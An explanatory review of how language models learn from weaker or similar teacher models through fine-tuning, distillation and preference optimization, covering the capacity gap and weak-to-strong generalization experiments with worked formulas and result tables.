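# Whether models trained on preferences from weaker or similar models gain capability or copy errors

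## How does one model learn from another model's answers and preferences?

A language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it to answer questions and follow instructions (post-training). Much of the post-training data now comes from other language models, because a model can write or grade hundreds of thousands of answers for far less than people would charge.

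The model being trained is the student, and any model whose outputs are used to train it is a teacher. The teacher is usually more capable than the student, but sometimes it is equally capable or weaker, because a better teacher costs too much or the student is already among the strongest models. It is then unclear whether the student will gain abilities the teacher lacks or copy the teacher's mistakes and habits.

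In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) start with a student model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, that has eight billion parameters and solves 76.0% of the problems in GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic word problems. Their teachers include four small models that score below the student. Two Qwen models solve 66.2% and 39.2% of the problems, and two Llama models solve 75.7% and 44.4%.

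A teacher model can act as a generator, writing the answers on which the student trains, or as a judge, ranking or scoring answers from any source. In the original training recipe for Tülu 3, as Geng and colleagues describe it, strong models of around 70 billion parameters wrote several answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o, an even stronger model, scored them. Geng and colleagues propose replacing this with a method that uses no judge. The larger of two small models writes the preferred answer and the smaller one writes the other, so model size serves as a proxy for answer quality. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, describes combining judge-scored pairs with pairs ranked by model size.

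If a strong judge ranked the weak answers, a student reported to have improved on "weak data" may have gained some of the judge's ability through the ranking.

### Whole answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the student trains to reproduce given answers. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ with tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training pushes down this quantity, the loss:

$$L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

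Here $\theta$ denotes the student's adjustable parameters, $\pi_\theta$ the probabilities the student assigns, and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before position $t$. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, but only 0.22 once training raises that probability to 0.8. When a teacher wrote the answers, this procedure is also called sequence-level distillation. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) describes it as SFT on the teacher's text.

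The formula does not depend on whether the answer is right. If the teacher wrote that 7 × 8 = 54, training raises the probability of "54". Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, note that a student that minimizes the SFT loss perfectly gives each answer exactly as often as the training data do. They also point out that the limit comes from the data, not the loss. If a program first removes the teacher's wrong solutions, the same loss trains the student on solutions that are better than the teacher's average.

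### Token probabilities

A written answer shows one token at each position, but the teacher computed a probability for every token it could have written there. Distillation in its classical form trains the student to match all of those probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two distributions $P$ and $Q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{Q(c)}$$

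The formula uses $P$ as the weights to average, over every possible token $c$, the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. The result is zero when the distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose that after "7 × 8 =" a weak teacher gives probability 0.5 to "56", 0.4 to "54" and 0.1 to "63", while the student gives 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05. The divergence is 0.23 with the teacher as $P$ and the student as $Q$ (forward KL), and 0.19 with the two swapped (reverse KL). Forward KL gives more weight to tokens that are likely under the teacher, so it mainly penalizes the student for giving those tokens too little probability. Reverse KL gives more weight to tokens that are likely under the student, so it mainly penalizes the student for producing tokens that are unlikely under the teacher. The two therefore lead to different approximations when a small student cannot match its teacher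 exactly. Both are zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's, which in this example means lowering the student's probability for the correct answer from 0.8 to 0.5.

Distillation also requires choosing whose text to compare the two models on. Off-policy distillation uses text from the teacher or another fixed source, but a student in use has to continue its own text, errors included. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, give the example of a student that takes a wrong step in a mathematical solution, after which the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue. They also cite an older result from imitation learning theory, in which an error rate of $\epsilon$ per step can, in the worst case, produce a total error on the order of $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because one mistake leads to situations that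 the training never covered.

On-policy distillation has the student write the text and the teacher score it, token by token. According to *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the default is to minimize the reverse KL at each position of the student's own answer:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta} \Big[ \sum_t D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big) \Big]$$

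where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over answers that the student writes. In effect each token earns a reward equal to $\log(\pi_T/\pi_\theta)$, positive if the teacher gives that token more probability than the student does. In the multiplication example, a student that writes "56" earns $\log(0.5/0.8) = -0.47$, and one that writes "54" earns $+0.98$. So moving to the student's own text corrects the student in the places where it needs correcting, but the target is still the teacher.

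### Preference pairs

The third kind of signal is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older way to use such pairs, first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, then trains the language model to earn high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do both steps with a single loss.

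They assume that every answer has some hidden reward $r(x,y)$ and that the chance of $y_c$ beating $y_r$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. They then ask for the model that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the student from before preference training. The solution has a simple form:

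$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the student near the reference, and $Z(x)$ only makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this equation for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. Only the difference between two rewards matters, so the awkward term $Z(x)$ cancels, and what remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO), averaged over all pairs:

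$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} \right)$$

Rafailov and colleagues call the quantity $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ the implicit reward. It measures how much more likely an answer has become since preference training began. Some later work, including *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026), divides each answer's implicit reward by the number of tokens in that answer, which reduces the influence of length.

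Here is one step with invented numbers and $\beta = 0.1$. An answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so values around −40 are normal.

| | Log-probability of chosen answer | Log-probability of rejected answer | Difference in implicit reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | −42 | −40 | 0 | 0.693 |
| After, case A | −41 | −43 | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| After, case B | −44 | −46 | 0.4 | 0.513 |

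Before the update, the student equals the reference, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5$. In case A, the chosen answer's log-probability rises by 1 and the rejected answer's falls by 3. The gap between them widens by 4, which $\beta$ scales to 0.4, and the loss falls. In case B, both answers become less likely, the chosen one by a factor of about 7 and the rejected one by a factor of about 400. The gap again widens by 4, so the loss is the same as in case A.

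Probabilities must add up to one, so in case B the lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call the fall in the chosen answer's probability "likelihood displacement". It can do real damage unless the answers that gain probability are just as good as the chosen one. Each DPO update pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, but the same parameters produce both answers. When the two are similar, lowering the probability of the rejected answer can also lower that of the chosen one.

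### A ceiling or a direction

These losses suggest two different expectations about weak teachers.

The first is imitation. SFT and distillation minimize their loss when the student matches its data or its teacher, so the teacher's level is a ceiling and the student learns to copy the teacher's errors. With a teacher at 66%, the 76% student would fall ten points if training worked perfectly. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe this as the natural worry about weak supervision, since the student is trained to copy its supervisor. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, make the same argument about on-policy distillation and add that a strong student risks losing general ability it already had.

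The second expectation is that a comparison supplies a direction, and that a student can follow it past both answers. The DPO mathematics gives some reason to think so. Let one generator, with probabilities $p_c$, write every chosen answer and another, with probabilities $p_r$, write every rejected one. Then the ratio $p_c/p_r$ determines how likely an answer is to be the chosen one, and it takes the place of the exponentiated reward in the solution above:

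$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \left( \frac{p_c(y \mid x)}{p_r(y \mid x)} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) derives the special case in which the reference model writes the chosen answers. Anything the two generators have in common cancels out of the ratio, so training applies only their difference to the student's starting point.

We can estimate the size of the effect by counting each answer as either correct or wrong, assuming that every problem is equally hard, and setting $\beta = 1$. The 66.2% teacher is 1.69 times as likely as the 39.2% teacher to be correct and 0.56 times as likely to be wrong, so the comparison multiplies the student's odds of a correct answer by about 3. This would raise the student's accuracy from 76% to roughly 91%. If the labels were swapped, so that the worse teacher's answers counted as chosen, the same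 calculation would give 51%.

The 91% should not be taken as a forecast, because the formula is so idealized that it yields practically 100% with $\beta = 0.1$. It assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that the student learns correctness from the pairs. A real student has only the texts to go on, and it could just as well learn that chosen answers are longer. Geng and colleagues state the expectation more cautiously in their delta learning hypothesis, which holds that some natural pairs have a chosen answer no better than the student's own work, so that SFT on it does not help, yet preference training on these pairs still improves the student beyond that answer. The hypothesis does not cover how common such pairs are.

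A simple experiment can distinguish the two expectations. One copy of the 76% student trains by SFT on the 66% teacher's answers. Another trains by DPO on the same answers, each paired with an answer from the 39% teacher. Both are then tested on new problems. If the student only imitates, both copies will fall toward 66%. If comparison works as the formula suggests, the DPO copy will score above 76%, and a third copy trained with swapped labels will score below 76%. A score of 70% would be hard to interpret because the student would still beat its teacher but would have lost ability.

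However, a student could raise its total score to 80% while still picking up particular mistakes from its teacher. To check for this, researchers can take the problems the teacher got wrong and count how often the student gives the same wrong answer before and after training.

### New knowledge or elicitation

If the DPO copy does end above 76%, the ability could have come from the teachers, or the student could already have had it and used it unreliably. Training that brings out ability already present is called elicitation, and it is why Burns and colleagues hope weak supervision can work. They argue that a pretrained model that can write complicated code should also have some ability to judge whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor would only need to elicit that ability.

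Li and Liu make the distinction usable by defining a model's accessible support as the behaviors it can practically produce within a finite budget of attempts. Some correct answers appear on nearly every try. Others are rare but appear under repeated sampling, and training can make them common without adding anything new. A third group requires a long chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling hardly ever completes. They count a gain as a new capability only if training changes which behaviors the model can reach, and they stress that a higher score alone cannot establish this.

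The usual test is to let the untrained student try each problem many times and record whether any attempt succeeds, a measure known as pass@k for k attempts. A student with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each try has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 independent tries. If training makes the student solve that problem reliably, the training is better described as elicitation, meaning that it drew out an ability the student already had. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) applies this test with up to 256 attempts per problem. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) also distinguish accuracy from capability and ask whether a distilled student has gained new knowledge or only better patterns of reasoning. The test is rough. School arithmetic problems have short numerical answers, so a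 model given enough attempts will get some right by luck. The result also depends on how many attempts are allowed.

With weak teachers, any gain seems more likely to come from elicitation than from new knowledge, but average scores do not rule out new knowledge. The Llama teacher scored 75.7% and the student 76.0%, but they may fail on different problems. The student could then improve by imitating the teacher on problems that only the teacher gets right.

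## Does a stronger teacher always make a better student?

Researchers have repeatedly trained the same student on two teachers and got the better result from the worse one. This contradicts the usual advice, which is to pick the strongest teacher available because it makes fewer mistakes for the student to copy. Researchers call the problem of stronger teachers producing worse students the capacity gap, where capacity means the range of behavior that a model of a given size can represent.

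Distillation became popular in 2015, when Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean trained small networks to match the probabilities of large ones. They thought much of the benefit came from the probabilities of the wrong answers. Suppose an image classifier gives a photo of a dog scores of 5 for "dog", 2 for "cat" and 0 for "truck", which convert to probabilities of 94.6%, 4.7% and 0.6%. A student that matches these numbers learns that the dog looks more like a cat than a truck, which the label "dog" alone would not show. Dividing the scores by a "temperature" of 4 before converting them gives 57%, 27% and 16%, so the wrong answers count for more in training.

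In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant* (2019), Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues tried increasingly large teachers on one small student. The student was an image classifier with two convolutional layers, and its teachers had four, six, eight or ten. Larger teachers were more accurate, but the student's accuracy rose at first and then fell. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggest that a larger teacher predicts better, but that it also computes something too complex for the student to reproduce and its predictions become too certain. For example, if the scores above doubled to 10, 4 and 0, the probability of "cat" would drop from 4.7% to 0.25%. A higher temperature can undo some of this, and they tuned the temperature, so certainty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

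Their remedy was a teacher assistant, a medium-sized network that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the student reached 70.2% accuracy without a teacher, 72.6% with the ten-layer teacher and 73.5% with a four-layer assistant in between. In their other comparisons, the assistant added 0.3 to 0.8 points. Each figure is the best test result from 120 trials with different settings, so some of these gains may come from the search over settings. The best assistant was about midway between teacher and student in accuracy, but not in size.

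*Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) describes how Cho and Hariharan stopped training the teacher early, which made it less accurate but easier for a small student to follow. The paper also points out that errors can build up along a chain of assistants, so its method trains the student on all of them at once.

### Why a strong teacher can be hard to learn from

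The oldest explanation for why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student is that a small student cannot represent what a large teacher computes. *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) derives a bound on the student's performance with an error term that grows with the difference in capacity. As the teacher grows, the benefit of better supervision outweighs this term at first, but eventually the term becomes larger. Such a bound shows only that the student's performance can decline.

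*Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026) uses a simplified model in which the teacher and the student are classifiers with parameters $w_*$ and $w_0$. The student can learn only the part of the difference $w_* - w_0$ that the training data expose, and a small student learns only as much of that part as it can represent. Suppose the difference is (3, 4, 12) and the data vary only in the first two directions. A large student learns (3, 4, 0), and a small one that can adjust only the first direction learns (3, 0, 0). Improving the teacher in the other two directions does not help the small student. The model can explain why a student stops improving as its teacher gets stronger, but not why it would get worse.

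A second explanation is that the teacher's reasoning may be too long for the student to reproduce without error. If a student gets each step right 98% of the time and never corrects its errors, it completes ten steps correctly 82% of the time but a hundred steps only 13% of the time. This calculation may underestimate the student's accuracy, because long solutions often include checks that catch errors.

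Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, compared two 32-billion-parameter teachers, one that writes short solutions and one that writes long ones. If long reasoning overwhelms small students, the smallest students should do better with the teacher that writes short solutions, and this advantage should disappear as students get larger. Only two of the ten tasks on which training consistently helped showed this pattern. Even when the researchers limited the length of the students' answers, the smallest student did better with the teacher that writes long solutions at every limit. Length therefore looks like a minor cause, at least on these tasks.

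The third explanation is that a strong teacher writes text that the student would rarely produce. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Curriculum Learning-Guided Progressive Distillation in Large Language Models* with the student's average loss on the teacher's solutions, which is higher when the student assigns the text a lower probability. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on solutions from three larger ones, using either the easiest or hardest fifth of the GSM8K training problems.

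| Teacher | Problems | Teacher's accuracy | Student's loss on teacher's text | Student's accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Easy | 85.5% | 0.229 | 41.8% |
| 3B | Easy | 92.8% | 0.230 | 44.0% |
| 7B | Easy | 96.7% | 0.235 | 43.2% |
| 1.5B | Hard | 61.1% | 0.373 | 39.4% |
| 3B | Hard | 82.3% | 0.352 | 42.0% |
| 7B | Hard | 90.6% | 0.340 | 42.4% |

The student scored 41.4% before training, so the 1.5B teacher's solutions to hard problems made it worse. On easy problems, the student scored 0.8 points higher with the 3B teacher than with the 7B teacher, whose text it assigned a slightly lower probability. Cao and colleagues take this as evidence that a teacher has to be both competent and close to the student. But that gap is about as large as the variation between their repeated runs, and on hard problems the student assigned the highest probability to the strongest teacher's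 text. *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* also points out that unlikely text can expose the student to knowledge it does not yet have.

### How large should the teacher be?

If both strength and nearness matter, there should be a best teacher size for each student. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, later a 2025 conference paper, looked for it in two families of language models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They made each student by pruning its teacher, which means removing the parameters that contribute least, and then trained it on a mixture of the teacher's token probabilities and the real text. The best teacher size $T^*$ grew almost exactly in proportion to the student size $S$:

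$$T^* \approx 2.5\, S$$

The straight line fits very well, although each family had only a handful of teacher sizes to choose from. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) also finds an optimal teacher size, and its fitted formula produces a U-shaped curve.

Zhang and colleagues then made students with about three billion parameters, for which the rule recommends a teacher with around seven billion. The table shows scores on arithmetic (GSM8K), general knowledge (MMLU) and programming (HumanEval).

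| Teacher | Teacher's GSM8K | Student's GSM8K | Student's MMLU | Student's HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 14.1 | 8.1 | 28.5 | 11.0 |
| LLaMA2 13B | 24.1 | 5.3 | 26.8 | 10.4 |
| LLaMA2 70B | 53.4 | 3.6 | 26.9 | 7.3 |
| LLaMA3.1 8B | 48.8 | 10.4 | 31.7 | 18.5 |

The 70B model was by far the best of the LLaMA2 teachers at arithmetic, but it produced the worst arithmetic student. (The MMLU scores mean little, since guessing gives 25%.) LLaMA3.1 8B was nearly as good at arithmetic as the 70B model and produced the best student of all. So a stronger teacher helped when its strength came from better training instead of more parameters.

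The student pruned from the 70B model may have done badly because it started with only about 4% of its teacher's parameters, against roughly 43% for the one pruned from the 7B model. Kajitsuka and colleagues also point out that this set-up is unusual, since developers normally train teacher and student separately. The factor of 2.5 may therefore not apply to students trained that way.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a 5B assistant between the 7B teacher and the 3B student, and it slightly lowered the student's scores on all their benchmarks. They did not try one between the 70B teacher and the student, where the gap is larger.

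### Weaker teachers in pretraining

Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, avoided the pruning problem by training every student from scratch. They also separated two ways of making a teacher stronger, more parameters and more training text. Four model sizes and six amounts of text gave them 24 teachers. The main student had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 50 billion tokens, with a loss that mixes real text with the teacher's probabilities:

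$$L = (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{text}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{teacher}}$$

Here $L_{\text{text}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token of the text, and $L_{\text{teacher}}$ is the forward KL divergence from the teacher. When $\alpha = 0$, the student has no teacher. Lu and Liu tried six other values of $\alpha$ for each teacher and reported the best. The table shows the average relative change in the student's accuracy on 15 benchmarks, compared with having no teacher.

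| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | +0.9% |
| 30 billion | +1.3% | +1.4% | +2.6% | +4.3% |
| 50 billion | +0.7% | +1.5% | +3.4% | +3.2% |
| 80 billion | +0.9% | +1.8% | +3.6% | +3.9% |
| 100 billion | +0.7% | +1.9% | +3.3% | +3.2% |
| 300 billion | +1.5% | +4.3% | +3.5% | +2.8% |

The student averaged 40.1% without a teacher, so a relative gain of 4.3% is about 1.7 percentage points. A 0.7B teacher, smaller than the student and trained on less text (30 billion tokens), still raised the student's accuracy by 1.3%, or about half a point. That could be partly luck, because picking the best of six runs makes a small gain more likely, and the same teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text.

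The result for a teacher that differed from the student only in its random seed is more convincing. This teacher improved the student's accuracy by 1.5%, its prediction of text like the training data by 1.0% and its prediction of other text by 3.5%. Larger students also gained from smaller teachers in some ways. An 8.0B student with a 3.8B teacher became 0.6% worse at predicting text like its training data, but 4.8% better at predicting other text and 1.8% more accurate on benchmarks.

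In this set-up, the text always supplies a real next token, so the student need not rely on a weak teacher alone. The best $\alpha$ for most of the weaker teachers was 0.2, which means 80% of the loss came from real text. Lu and Liu generally found that training on the teacher alone was worse than mixing the two. Their result shows that a weak teacher's probabilities can add something to good data, but not that they can replace it.

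The strongest teacher, an 8.0B-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, improved the student less than the same model did after 30 billion tokens, and less than a 1.7B model trained on 300 billion. The pattern was similar for prediction of unfamiliar text, which is a smoother measure than benchmark accuracy. On that measure, the gain from the 8.0B teacher fell from 8.9% at 100 billion tokens to 7.2% at 300 billion. The strongest teacher was still better than no teacher.

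### Stronger teachers supply more correct answers

A strong teacher has an extra advantage when the student trains on written solutions instead of token probabilities. Developers usually discard solutions with a wrong final answer, so a teacher that solves more problems leaves more solutions to train on, especially for hard problems.

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) removed this advantage by keeping only the problems that both of its teachers solved. This sensibly isolates the effect of how each teacher explains things, but a developer choosing a teacher would have no reason to throw away good solutions. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated the experiments using the paper's published data and also tested the students before training. In most cases training had made the students worse, whichever teacher they learned from, so the original comparison mostly showed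 which teacher harmed them less.

They then looked for tasks where a student had more to gain, and chose 15 from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning puzzles, on which the teachers as a group beat the students by more than 30 points. They compared Qwen teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters, using all of each teacher's correct solutions for training. Training consistently helped on 11 tasks, and 8 of these still showed signs of a capacity gap, with the smallest students learning more from the smaller teacher.

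Kajitsuka and colleagues base their case for strong teachers mainly on two tasks, sorting words and closing brackets in the right order, where the teachers differed substantially in ability. On these tasks, the stronger teacher's students did as well as or better than the weaker teacher's at every size. The stronger teacher also supplied 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct solutions, and most of its advantage disappeared when the researchers kept only the problems that both teachers had solved. So its students did better mostly because it supplied more correct solutions, and less because its explanations were better.

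Two tasks are a small sample, and each test had only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about five points. The same uncertainty applies to the eight tasks that seemed to show a capacity gap. When Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated four representative tasks with three random seeds, they found no consistent capacity-gap pattern across the seeds.

### Compatible ways of reasoning

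In on-policy distillation the student writes the answers itself, so how the teacher scores the student's tokens matters more directly than how many problems the teacher can solve. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, found that a teacher's test scores could be a poor guide to how well it does this scoring.

The student, R1-Distill-1.5B, is a small model that writes out long mathematical reasoning. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the same model after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The other, R1-Distill-7B, is a larger model from the same family and scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B. The student closed more than 80% of the gap between its score and JustRL-1.5B's when JustRL-1.5B was the teacher, but did not improve at all with R1-Distill-7B.

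Li and colleagues then reversed the first experiment by making JustRL-1.5B the student and its much weaker earlier version the teacher. The student lost everything it had gained from reinforcement learning. When they used the 7B model as the teacher instead, the student fell to almost the same level, even though this teacher scored slightly higher than the student had before training.

Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, a version of R1-Distill-7B with further reinforcement learning, improved the original 1.5B student substantially, so size was not the obstacle. Li and colleagues conclude that the teacher needs abilities beyond what the student's own training already covered. The 7B and 1.5B models had learned from the same data by the same recipe, so they were nearly identical as teachers for the student.

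They also conclude that teacher and student need compatible "thinking patterns". They measure compatibility by comparing the tokens, normally 16, to which each model assigns the highest probability at each point in the student's answer. In the successful run with JustRL-1.5B, the share of tokens on both lists rose from about 72% to 91%, while in the failed run it barely changed. Training only on the shared tokens worked about as well as training on the student's full list. But overlap doesn't reliably predict how well training will work. In another experiment, practice problems taken from the teacher's own training gave better results even though overlap was lower, because the student put more of its probability on the tokens the two models shared.

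The failed 7B teacher's scores still separated the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.75 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.73 for JustRL-1.5B. Li and colleagues suspect that the 7B teacher's corrections to different tokens partly cancelled each other out, but they did not test this. If they are right, a strong model can be useful as a judge of whole answers and still fail as a token-by-token teacher.

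What the student gained from JustRL-1.5B may still be elicitation and not new knowledge, since Li and colleagues judged it by average accuracy.

Li and colleagues recommend starting with SFT on the teacher's answers when the teacher reasons differently from the student. A 1.7B student that first trained on 200,000 answers from a 4B teacher did better in later on-policy distillation than one that skipped this step. The first student also saw much more of the teacher's output, so the improvement may not come only from reasoning more like the teacher.

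### Changing the teacher or the student

Developers can also train a strong teacher to write more like the student, instead of looking for one that already does. *TeacherGRPO* (Lei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 3B teacher and a 0.5B student. The first attempt simply trained the teacher to match the student's probabilities, and the results on two tasks were very different. On questions about dates, the teacher's accuracy fell from 58.6% to 53.9%, but the student it then taught scored 38.5% instead of 29.0%. On commonsense questions, the teacher fell from 71.5% to 61.2%, and the student scored 26.8% instead of 47.3%. A weaker teacher that writes more like the student can therefore help a lot, but not if it has forgotten too much.

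Lei and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, which rewarded the teacher for correct answers and for staying close to the student, and penalized needless length. The teacher's 0.5B students gained between 3.7 and 6.3 points on average over ordinary distillation, depending on the method. The teacher also became slightly more accurate overall, so its closeness to the student may not explain the whole gain.

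Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Teacher-Student Capability Gaps with Recurrent Computation*, changed the student instead. An ordinary language model starts again from its first layer for each token. Their recurrent student also receives the last layer's result for the previous token, which gives it more computation to build on and adds only about 3% to its parameters. If students fail to benefit from large teachers because they lack capacity, this change should help.

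Ordinary and recurrent students with 0.4 billion parameters learned by on-policy distillation from teachers with 0.8 to 3.9 billion. On GSM8K, the ordinary student scored between 35.7% and 36.7% whatever the teacher's size, while the recurrent student rose from 44.0% to 47.2% as the teachers got larger. On MATH500, a harder set of problems, the ordinary student rose from 24.4% to 28.2% and the recurrent student from 25.8% to 34.2%.

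The recurrent student was already 8.7 points ahead on GSM8K without a teacher, so most of its lead there didn't come from having one. With the largest teacher, its lead grew to 10.7 points on GSM8K and from 3.0 to 6.0 on MATH500. These are single runs, and recurrent students need more computation to train. The effect was also less clear when Huang and colleagues converted an existing 0.5B Qwen model. Compared with training without a teacher, a 7B teacher raised the ordinary version's GSM8K score by 4.4 points and the recurrent version's by 3.8. The results are consistent with their hypothesis of limited capacity but don't rule out other explanations.

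### When to choose the nearer teacher

Developers can sometimes use both a small and a large teacher. Cao and colleagues ranked the training problems by difficulty, then used a smaller teacher for the easy half and a larger one for the hard half. Their 0.5B student reached 48.2% on GSM8K, compared with 44.9% with the small teacher alone and 44.6% with the large one alone. Swapping the two teachers gave only 45.1%.

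If only one teacher will be used, the stronger candidate is the better choice when the student is far from mastering the task, the candidates differ widely in how many problems they solve, and the student will train on their correct solutions. The stronger candidate is also better when it has had useful training that the student lacks. But the student must be able to learn what makes the teacher stronger. In *DOPD*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) strengthened a teacher by showing it hints that the student could not see. The student improved briefly and then got worse, because it was imitating answers that depended on the hints.

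A teacher closer to the student is the better choice when the candidates solve about the same number of problems, or when the student has to match token probabilities and the stronger teacher would continue the student's text very differently. A larger model from the same family, with the same training, may add little even if it scores higher. Many of the differences are only a few points, so a short trial with each candidate is a better guide than a fixed size ratio, as long as the student is also scored before training.

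## Can a student outperform the weaker model that labels its data?

A teacher that only labels data gives the student less to copy than one that writes whole solutions, because the training data contains none of the teacher's own writing. But some of the labels are wrong, and the student may still copy those errors.

In December 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a student model can outperform the weaker model that labels its data. They were worried about future models that are more capable than the people supervising them. They couldn't experiment on such models, so they had small language models supervise large ones.

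Each of their experiments has three steps. A small model trains on half of the data with correct labels, which makes it the teacher. The teacher labels the other half, and a larger model, the student, trains on those labels. Finally, another copy of the larger model trains on correct labels, and its score shows how well the student could have done. When the student beats its teacher, Burns and colleagues call this weak-to-strong generalization. They measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

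$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the student's score when it is trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as correct ones.

One of the smaller experiments used image classifiers. The teacher was AlexNet, a network from 2012, which classified 56.6% of the images correctly. A more modern student reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct labels, so its PGR was 7.6/18.3, or 0.42. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. Another student reached only 60.7% with AlexNet's labels, but its PGR was 0.58 because it reached just 63.7% with correct labels.

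### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. The table shows the results of simply training the student on the weak labels.

| Task | What the teacher supplies | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | A yes-or-no label, such as whether an answer is correct | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
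| Chess puzzles | The best next move | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, up to about 0.4 or more when teacher and student were close |
| Reward modelling | Which of two chatbot answers people prefer | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

Students outperform their teachers in almost every setting. But PGR measures improvement from the teacher's score rather than from the student's score before training. This matters in chess, where some students with very weak teachers ended up worse at the puzzles than the same models with no puzzle training.

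Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess. Training in small steps, with each newly trained model labelling data for a slightly larger one, improved the chess results. This helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

Reward modelling is the task closest to preference training, so its low PGR is the most discouraging result. Burns and colleagues don't establish the reason, but two of their experiments suggest possible explanations. When the gap between teacher and student was large, the student's accuracy rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, which suggests that it was starting to learn the teacher's errors. Stopping at the best moment added about 0.05 to the PGR, but finding that moment requires correct labels. In the other experiment, first training the student to continue the conversations and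 answers as ordinary text, without preference labels, added 0.1 to 0.2.

The two changes together raised the PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4, similar to the other tasks. So part of the problem may be that the students were unfamiliar with this kind of text. But people or stronger models wrote some of the answers, and the students may have learned something useful from them.

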